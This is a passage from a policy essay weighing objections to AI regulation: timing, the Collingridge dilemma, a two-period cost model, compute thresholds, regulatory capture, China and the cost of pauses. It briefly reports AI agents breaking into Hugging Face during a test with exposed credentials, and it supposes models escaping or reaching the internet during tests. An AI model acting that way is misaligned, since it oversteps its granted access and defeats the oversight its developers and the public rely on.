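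McGinnis's remedy also requires some of the knowledge he thinks regulators lack. An official who can't tell dangerous from harmless research doesn't know which to subsidize. McGinnis could answer that a misplaced subsidy only wastes money, while a misplaced ban stops useful work. That is often true, but a misplaced subsidy could also speed up dangerous work, which might be worse than delaying something harmless.

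### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) later explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

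Some who consider regulation premature expect AI to change society over decades, because an invention has little effect until companies turn it into products and people reorganize their work around it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise factories' productivity. The gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

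Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption further. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because the cars had to manage easier roads before engineers could let them onto harder ones. They expect other risky uses of AI to follow the same path. They argue that if somebody told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. If they are right, governments will usually have time to notice a problem and respond.

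They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before more measurements settled the matter. Research that could settle the question about AI as clearly would be well worth waiting for. But the asteroid stayed the same while astronomers measured it, and AI developers replace their models every few months, so a reassuring result about one model may not apply to the next.

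Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments can't use cost-benefit analysis to decide what to do about catastrophic risks from AI, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that the lack of a numerical estimate is no reason to delay regulation. He imagines scientists warning the head of a US agency about a substantial risk that they can't quantify. An agency head who did nothing because the scientists gave no percentage would look careless.

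Narayanan and Kapoor also make an objection that doesn't depend on numbers, which is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is attractive when someone's choices mainly affect themselves, but it is less helpful to a developer whose model could kill strangers, because the strangers can also reasonably reject the developer's belief that the model is safe.

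### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find and fix flaws in their software, and could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whether or not an attacker used AI. They mostly oppose "nonproliferation", which tries to keep powerful models in few hands through licences or bans on publishing weights. They think a society that depends on such limits is badly exposed once somebody steals or copies a model.

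Resilience is worth funding on almost any view of AI, but some of it also needs binding rules, since a company that sells DNA may not screen its orders unless the law requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of regulation. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a false trade-off, and they support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But they object that rules can set categories too early. For instance, a law that treats all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk would burden software that only reads scanned forms.

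The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* appeared in May 2026, after AI's growing ability to find software flaws had led to calls for stricter controls. The paper calls a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. It argues that more extraordinary measures need better justification. The paper notes that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

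People who consider regulation premature also doubt that restrictions on AI would last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no similar bottleneck, and the models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. The longer a government tried to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, the more control it would need over what people may build and publish.

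In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, so slow adoption is not much reassurance about misuse. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. A day later, in a post on the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

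They wrote both pieces before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which challenges part of their theory. They had argued in 2025 that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment rather than its development, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the main model involved was unreleased. No one had given the agents access to the company's systems after seeing them work reliably elsewhere. But the agents used credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, so the incident also supports the case for better defences.

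### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better information can make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

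Cars are one of his examples. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with them was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time everyone understood the damage from exhaust fumes and traffic, whole cities depended on cars.

Some decisions about AI fit this pattern. A developer can keep a model's weights private, but nobody can recall them after thousands of people have downloaded copies. A hospital could reject an AI records system this year far more easily than remove one in ten years, when no staff remember how to work without it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that if AI spreads over decades, most of this dependence is still a long way off.

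Collingridge's dilemma also applies to laws. A new law is easiest to change before companies have organized themselves around it, which is also when legislators know least about its effects. The dilemma therefore doesn't support acting either early or late. Collingridge recommended choices that a government can easily correct if they prove mistaken.

### A two-period example

A simple model shows when waiting is worth it. Suppose a government can adopt a rule now, or wait two years and then decide. The rule costs B whenever the government adopts it. If the government waits, it has a chance r of learning that the rule was needless, and then it never pays B. But waiting also adds a chance p of a disaster that the rule would have prevented, with a loss of L. The expected costs are:

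- acting now: B
- waiting: (1 − r)B + pL

Waiting is cheaper if (1 − r)B + pL is less than B, which simplifies to:

rB > pL

The expected saving from discovering that the rule is needless must be greater than the expected loss from going without it for two years.

Suppose L is $1 trillion, roughly the value of 70,000 lives by the US Department of Transportation's figure, and r is 50 percent. The government is considering two separate proposals, an expensive licensing scheme and a cheaper rule requiring developers to test their models.

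| | Licensing scheme | Testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule (B) | $20 billion | $500 million |
| Added chance of disaster from waiting (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected saving from waiting (rB) | $10 billion | $250 million |
| Expected loss from waiting (pL) | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Total cost of acting now | $20 billion | $500 million |
| Total cost of waiting | $11 billion | $750 million |

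The government should adopt the testing rule now and wait before adopting the licensing scheme, even though the scheme would reduce the risk by twice as much. Adopting the scheme now would make sense only if p were above 1 in 100, while the threshold for the testing rule is only 1 in 4,000. Anyone who calls AI regulation premature therefore has to specify which rule they mean.

Much of the disagreement about timing is over the values of r and p. McGinnis thought the danger improbable, so he would presumably choose a high r and a very low p. Someone who accepts METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving may expect p to rise with every month that governments wait.

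This model's most important omission is that a rule might be badly designed. Suppose a testing rule written now has a 50 percent chance of being useless, perhaps because it makes developers test for the wrong abilities. Acting now would then cost $500 million plus half of the $500 million expected loss, or $750 million. Waiting would cost the same, and a government that acted now might also have to pay to replace the bad rule, so on these numbers the objection succeeds even against the cheap rule.

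The model also leaves out the two years of compliance costs that companies avoid if the government waits, which is another point in favour of waiting. Other omissions favour acting now. A testing rule produces information about whether stricter rules are needed. If Collingridge is right, the rule may cost more than B later, once companies have built their businesses without it. The model also assumes that a legislature will pass the rule in two years if it proves necessary, which is optimistic, and that humanity will survive until then.

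### The evidence dilemma

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described a related problem as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a dangerous ability may appear too suddenly for them to prepare.

Collingridge thought a technology became hard to control as society came to depend on it, which usually takes years. But a new ability can appear in a single model, before anyone depends on it. If the next model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, companies' slow adoption of the previous one doesn't protect anybody. The evidence dilemma is therefore a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption, at least for misuse and loss of control.

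The report mentioned two approaches that might help. Governments or companies can decide in advance which safeguards must follow if tests show that a model has a certain ability. This avoids restricting models that turn out to be harmless, but it requires someone to run tests that work. The second approach is for a government to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. This protects better against surprises, but it could prevent the release of useful models if nobody can agree on how much evidence is enough.

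### Demanding evidence first

Several politicians have said that governments should see evidence of harm before they regulate. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Newsom also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the bill.

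*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that too high a standard of evidence favours inaction and makes governments neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to publish. The paper points out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

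These precedents show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it always is. The US government's fears about encryption, for example, deserved more scrutiny than they got. A better argument against the politicians' standard applies specifically to catastrophes. Proof that a model can cause mass casualties can come only from careful testing or from the casualties themselves, so a government that insists on proof can't reasonably refuse to require the tests.

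Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They list 15 goals that would help, including registering models, having outsiders assess the risks and reporting incidents. On this view, some regulation has to come before the evidence that would justify stricter rules.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's strategy of holding back on strict rules while preparing to make them rests on four assumptions:

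1. AI may, within ten years, change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology arrives.

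They conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing. Developers would have to report important information to the government, and independent auditors would check their safety policies. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, hire many more experts, test more models and help companies guard their weights against theft. Laws would let an agency update definitions as the technology changed, including figures like SB 1047's $100 million, without a new statute each time.

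Winter and Bullock think this would hardly slow developers down. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details, but none objected to the basic idea. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

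In the two-period model, the strategy raises r, because a government that tests AI models and collects reports is more likely to find out whether a stricter rule is needed. The strategy also makes a badly designed rule less likely. These are large advantages over waiting, and taxpayers rather than developers would bear most of the cost.

Officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments can abuse them. They believe the US Department of War has already done so by using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation.

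A more serious problem is that stricter rules may come too late. Winter and Bullock argue against hastily overriding state laws by pointing out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. That slow pace also counts against their own plan, because an agency that learned a company was about to release a dangerous model, and had no power to stop it, might have to wait months for Congress to act. They note that it would probably have been legal to release, without warning, a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos.

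One proposed partial solution is to pass rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. A legislature could, for example, let an agency delay a model's release if it fails a certain test. Companies would bear little of the burden until a model failed, and the agency could then act at once. A government that waits to regulate without any such rule takes a bigger risk than one that passes a few in advance.

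### Whether "too early" can excuse ignorance

If r is zero in the two-period model, the government has no prospect of learning anything by waiting, and waiting costs B + pL, which is more than the cost of acting now. The government therefore can't justify waiting by the hope of better information.

Most people who object to early rules accept that governments should learn more in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor call evidence gathering a "first-rate goal" of AI policy, and McGinnis wanted subsidies partly for the knowledge they would produce. Even Law & Liberty's essay against premature regulation advises policymakers to study AI and prepare to fill gaps in the law. But the essay also criticizes the Commerce Department's reporting rules, arguing that they would make new models slower and more expensive to develop and might deter some experiments. This objection is weak because the rules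 would require only a few emails a year, though it would be stronger if the government demanded detailed records of every experiment.

A government might instead leave the work to private groups. R Street Institute (2023) points out that professional bodies and nongovernmental groups already publicize the risks of algorithms and help coordinate the response. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that such groups are useful. But METR could do those reviews only because Anthropic cooperated, and a private group can't make a less willing developer open its records.

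A government can therefore reasonably say that it is too early to set up a licensing system, but this is a poor defence for not asking developers what they know. Asking takes little effort, and the answers would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous. The US federal government is especially open to this criticism because it dropped its reporting rule, and its voluntary tests are only a partial substitute.

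Collecting information is also pointless if no finding could change the government's decision. A government that is waiting should decide when it will next review the evidence and what result would make it act, such as a test in which a model guides a novice through making a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI isn't behaving like a normal technology, and they tried to make predictions that could show whether it is.

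## The objection that regulation would be misdirected

A government could act in time and still regulate the wrong thing. People who expect this make three complaints, often without separating them: concern about extinction takes attention away from people AI already harms, rules on large models miss the most dangerous activities, and regulation would itself cause deaths and make a catastrophe more likely. Each complaint needs different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

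### Present harms and extinction

The most careful version of the complaint about priorities is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems treat people. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to multiplying a 1 percent chance of extinction by trillions of future lives, because the result outweighs anything that could happen to people alive now. Stopping a welfare office from wrongly cutting off benefits, or a camera network from tracking protesters, could then never take priority. AlgorithmWatch adds that the 1 percent would come from polling experts rather than from observation, and that such calculations leave no room for rights.

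This is a good argument against letting the risk of extinction override everything else. It is weaker against the case for regulation, which can rest entirely on protecting people alive today, who also have a right not to die from an engineered virus.

AlgorithmWatch also claims that long-term concerns attract outsized resources. It cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, a figure from 2023. This shows that AI safety research is well funded, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to fighting discrimination.

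In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias and misinformation. In one experiment, these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The study tested only the effect of reading five headlines, so it can't show how years of lobbying would affect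 budgets or laws.

The evidence from research papers is more mixed. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, papers on AI safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5 and 7 percent, and their number nearly quadrupled. But at the technical conferences, where most of the papers appear, the share on ethics fell to 4.2 percent. Silva also found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

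These numbers support AlgorithmWatch's view that safety research pays little attention to discrimination. They are weaker evidence that fear of extinction has displaced other work, because hardly any of the safety papers were directly about catastrophes. 28 covered control, deception, dangerous abilities or biological risk, and most of the rest were about interpreting, attacking or training models. Surveillance and policing received equally little attention in the ethics research, where 27 of the 4,226 papers covered them.

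Legislators have not obviously neglected present harms either. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but their examples are easy to check. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Trump's December 2025 order likewise covers child protection but not catastrophic risk. Colorado did weaken its law on algorithmic discrimination, but the federal pressure on it came from people who wanted fewer state AI laws of any kind.

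Experts don't divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 of them rated 24 risks. The five they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years included false information and concentrated power as well as weapons and dangerous capabilities. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, though a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

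Some competition for resources is unavoidable. An inspector who spends the week on a hiring algorithm can't spend it on a frontier model, and regulators such as the European AI Office have few staff. That is a reason to hire more inspectors, or to divide their time according to how much harm they can prevent.

### Which activity should trigger the rules

Someone who agrees that catastrophic risk deserves attention can still think current laws regulate the wrong thing. Every rule has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply, and each of the usual triggers leaves gaps.

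Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Heron with 6 × 10^25 computing operations. Heron is extremely good at finding flaws in software. The EU's heavier duties apply to it because it is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26, so the company could release Heron there without publishing a risk summary.

Legislators like computing thresholds because a company can estimate how much computing it will use before it starts training. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to a model's danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic clarified that this total includes the training after the main run, according to a post on the forum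 LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore fall below California's threshold.

A lower threshold has the opposite problem of covering too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that a computing threshold must either rise over time or cover a large number of models. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made a similar complaint in October 2026 about a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, but raising the threshold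 to 10^26 would exempt Heron.

A trigger could instead be based on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set shared limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could stay under the limit while putting more effort into that later training. Testing for a specific danger, such as the ability to break into a bank, avoids this problem, but somebody has to run the test and the model has to show its full ability.

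Rules can also apply to uses. A law on medical decisions would bind a hospital that used Heron, or a much simpler program, to choose which patients see a doctor first. This is the best kind of rule for preventing discrimination, because the harm depends on what the hospital does with the software. It works badly for catastrophic misuse, because criminals don't register as users. It also doesn't cover a model that escapes during a test, before anyone has put it to use.

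When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he pointed to another weakness of rules based on model size. Swoboda and colleagues note that he argued small, specialized models could be at least as disruptive as the largest ones. A model trained only on viruses might need only a tiny fraction of Heron's computing power.

Rules can also apply to companies as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in 2025, suggesting that the rules could be triggered by a measure such as a company's annual spending on AI research. Heron's developer would then owe duties from the first day of training, whatever the model's size, and those duties could cover its internal tests and protection of the weights. SB 53 partly takes this approach by setting a $500 million revenue threshold, but it applies only to companies that have trained a model above the computing threshold.

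A company-wide rule can also cover activities that don't belong to any single model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log what it uses its chips for and publish the share devoted to making models more capable. They acknowledge that companies could cheat a basic version of the scheme, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

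The table shows who would have to take precautions under four simple rules, assuming that each rule covers development as well as sale.

| Event | Models above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 operations | Medical uses | Companies with over $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron escapes during a test | Developer | Nobody | Nobody | Developer |
| A hospital uses Heron to rank patients | Developer | Nobody | Hospital | Developer |
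| Criminals use Heron to attack a bank | Developer | Nobody | Nobody | Developer |
| A start-up trains a small copy on Heron's answers and releases it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

A legislature can combine these rules, and the company-wide rule and the medical rule would together cover the first three events. The small copy is the hardest to cover. A rule based on dangerous abilities could cover it, but only if somebody tested the copy, and testing every small model would be expensive. Requiring Heron's developer to stop others from copying the model might be cheaper.

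### Whether governments can be trusted with the problem

Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously oppose regulation because they expect governments to make things worse. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that companies often plan further ahead than politicians. In the discussion below the essay, he gives the example of a farmer about to retire. The farmer still looks after the soil because ruining it would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician in a final term has no such asset to sell.

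The example includes only the farmer and the buyer. If fertilizer from the farm poisons a village downstream, the price of the land may not fall. Similarly, an AI company's share price reflects the damages the company might have to pay, but not deaths beyond those it could pay for. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in some ways, but doubts that governments would improve them.

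*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates similar doubts with four short stories about what might follow heavy regulation. In one, a safety researcher named Alice thinks a new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has found. Her manager orders her to work instead on the model's trouble recognizing people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve it until she fixes that. The rule is about fairness, so work on a present harm takes effort away from a catastrophic one, the reverse of AlgorithmWatch's complaint.

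The story is plausible, since a company under pressure may well give compliance work to its safety team. How much this matters depends on the rule. A long list of prescribed tests can keep Alice busy with tests that no longer make sense, but requiring her employer to record her warning and show it to an outside auditor would have helped her.

### Capture by the largest companies

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei published a plan for Congress to require safety checks on frontier models. Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that compliance is a fixed cost, which large companies with one family of models can absorb but makers of many small custom models cannot.

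A fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on small companies than on large ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.04 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and 40 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A similar concern appears in one of the stories about heavy regulation, where a licensing law bans powerful open models, so everyone has to buy from a few giant companies, which end up running the economy.

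An exemption for small companies removes most of this disadvantage, which is why the revenue threshold in SB 53 is useful. But an exemption could also leave some risky models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability than through an approval system. Liability would suit start-ups better, but it would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

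Amodei's plan isn't wrong just because his company might profit from it. A law requiring airbags benefits car makers that already fit them, but it also benefits passengers. The better test is whether a rule would restrain the company that proposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applied roughly this test in the discussion below Tabarrok's essay. He feared that the rules then being considered would slow everyone except the large companies that most needed to slow down, and said this was partly why he had left OpenAI. He still supported regulation, but wanted targeted rules that companies were less likely to capture, such as requiring them to tell the public what their internal models can do.

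Critics on the left share the worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, the risk of capture is a reason for legislators to get advice from people outside the companies.

### China and relocation

Opponents of regulation often warn that strict rules would give China the lead in AI. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that House Speaker Mike Johnson did so in September 2026, when he rejected a moratorium and said safety was the companies' responsibility. In another story about heavy regulation, the United States shuts down its AI companies and researchers leave for India and Australia. Within four years the world faces the same danger, but the leading developers are in countries that care less about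 safety.

That story is about a ban, which gives companies a much stronger reason to leave than milder rules do. A company also can't escape rules on market access by moving. The EU's law, for example, applies to any provider that sells there. Moving would help a company more against rules on training and internal tests.

How much a rule would reduce an American lead depends on its design. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a law requires a month of tests before each release. If a company can keep building its next model during the tests, its customers get every model a month late, but the lead shrinks only once, to five months. If the company also can't use the new model in its own research until the tests are over, each generation may add another month of delay, which would eliminate the lead after six generations. But this stricter rule also does more to prevent a loss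 of control inside the company.

Some rules would help the United States compete. If a developer protects its model weights poorly, Chinese spies could quickly copy a model that cost billions of dollars to train, so a security requirement would protect the country's lead as well as the public.

China is also paying attention to the danger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the second version of a framework for managing frontier AI risks, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2026. The framework suggests that the two countries could discuss shared limits, which would reduce the disadvantages of restraint for both, though it is far from proof that Chinese developers would slow down.

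### Concentration of state power

A government that controls the most capable AI could use it to watch its citizens, weaken its opponents and stay in power. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, raised this danger in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay. He thinks that if rules were strict enough to satisfy people who consider doom very likely, they would have a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

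This objection is much more serious for a state-run AI project than for a duty to report incidents. Its seriousness is somewhere in between in the story about the laboratory that wants to study a model's inner workings. In that story, a regulator controls access to large amounts of computing power and approves defence contractors' requests, but repeatedly refuses the laboratory's harmless safety experiment.

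However, the state can gain control over AI without new legislation. *Locked Down*, an essay on US policy, describes how the executive has done so. Officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access to a restricted model, asked OpenAI to delay a release, and imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Companies went along partly because they feared something harsher. As decisions move to intelligence agencies and the evidence becomes classified, outsiders lose the chance to challenge those decisions.

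*Locked Down* therefore recommends passing a law soon, keeping civilian agencies involved and giving independent evaluators a formal role. This convincingly answers the fear of state power, at least in a country with working courts. A statute can limit what officials may demand and let a company appeal, which a phone call from the White House does not. In a country without independent courts, the same statute might only help officials abuse their power more efficiently.

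### Lives lost to delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases, slowing it down could kill people. In an exchange with Kokotajlo below Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett set a demanding test for a one-year pause. He counted every death in a year, about 0.7 percent of people, as a death caused by the pause, so the pause would have to reduce the risk of doom by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today.

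That bar is high because AI would probably not have saved all of those people. It also gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at 9, although extinction would kill the young as well. But if AI greatly extended lives, each death during the pause would take away more years of life than a death does now.

Kokotajlo and Barnett agreed on the method but disagreed about how much a one-year pause would reduce the risk. Kokotajlo accepted 0.7 percent as the threshold and thought a pause would easily exceed it. He guessed that a one-year pause, timed for the arrival of AGI, would improve the odds by at least 10 percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent and doubted that a pause would reduce it by that much.

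Kokotajlo also guessed that a one-year pause would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Suppose the ten-year pause would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points and the one-year pause by 5. By Barnett's threshold, the lives lost to the longer pause would offset about 7 of its 10 points, leaving a net gain of 3. Those lost to the shorter pause would offset 0.7 of its 5, leaving 4.3. Even someone who cares only about safety and present lives should then prefer the shorter pause. The same reasoning favours rules that delay only the riskiest models over rules that delay everything.

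### What the objections defeat

A government owes protection both to a job applicant whom an algorithm unfairly rejects and to people whom an engineered virus would kill. The objection about present harms can change how the government divides money and staff between these duties, but it can't cancel either one. Someone who objects to computing thresholds and wants to regulate companies or uses instead already assumes that the government should regulate something.

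Only the complaint about bad effects could defeat a duty to regulate, and only by showing that every available rule does more harm than good. Alice's wasted months, the flight of researchers to India and the deaths during a pause are effects of detailed approvals, bans and long delays. A rule requiring companies to disclose dangerous test results would keep few patients waiting and give companies little reason to move abroad, and a large company could hardly use it to drive an exempt start-up out of business.

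Tabarrok's distrust of politicians is broader and could apply even to disclosure, since officials might ignore or misuse the reports. But if officials can't be trusted with powers that a legislature has defined, they are at least as dangerous with the informal powers they already use over AI companies.

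## What a government would have to do to meet the duty

A duty to take reasonable measures lets a government choose which ones to take. The options range from a study that restricts nobody to a ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost every mental task. The more restrictive a measure is, the harder it is to call a government negligent for not adopting it. Requiring companies to disclose dangerous test results is one of the easiest measures to defend, but it might not be enough to meet the duty.

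### Finding out about the danger

A government can start by assessing the risk. Officials would describe the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, estimate how likely each one is, decide which department would respond, and revise the assessment every few months. This takes a small team and delays no research. The Covid-19 Inquiry criticized British officials for not planning for a pandemic caused by a new disease. A government that has never assessed AI would deserve similar criticism, even if the risk turned out to be tiny.

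Good assessments depend on experts. Hiring 100 specialists at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year. At the US figure of $14.2 million per life, that is worth paying if their work reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by about 1 in 470,000. The shortage of experts is a bigger problem than the money, because those who join a government may have to give up safety research elsewhere. In the United States, many would work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their own successors. A government without such experts can't judge what developers tell it, and if it never tried to hire them, the difficulty of the subject is a poor excuse.

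Employees often notice problems before anyone outside the company. Suppose an engineer finds that her company has switched off a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and her manager tells her to keep quiet. A whistleblower law lets her warn officials without losing her job. Some warnings will be mistaken, and a few employees may reveal trade secrets, but a confidential reporting channel limits the damage. Without such a law, the government loses a source of information that costs it almost nothing.

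If developers have a duty to report incidents, the government doesn't have to rely on one employee being brave enough to come forward. Reporting takes some staff time, but the hard part is deciding which incidents developers must report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. Legislators could reduce this problem by putting examples in the statute, such as an agent that reaches the open internet during a closed test.

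According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for incident reports within 180 days and exempt evaluators' reports from the Freedom of Information Act. Confidentiality might make companies franker, but it would also prevent the public from checking whether officials had acted on what they learned. A government that still requires no reports after the break-in at Hugging Face is relying on what companies volunteer.

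### Outside testing

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but a developer can fully comply with an inadequate framework. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an auditor would certify every year that a large developer follows its framework. For the very largest developers, a federally licensed independent organization would also judge whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this arrangement on the grounds that evaluators can update their methods without a new statute.

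Who pays the evaluators matters as much as who licenses them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But a company could replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one the following year. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage bonds paid for the ratings. The FRONTIER Act would worsen the problem by giving licensed evaluators broad immunity from lawsuits.

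Government testers avoid this conflict, but they need enough staff to keep up with releases. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposal under which CAISI would test every frontier model but couldn't block a release. Under the proposal, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline. If companies released 30 models a year and CAISI had time to test 10, the other 20 would reach the public without a CAISI test.

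Testing costs more than reporting and can delay a release by weeks. A government that decides against testing needs a better reason than a lack of evidence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would set up a testing programme to give Congress that evidence.

### Powers to stop a model

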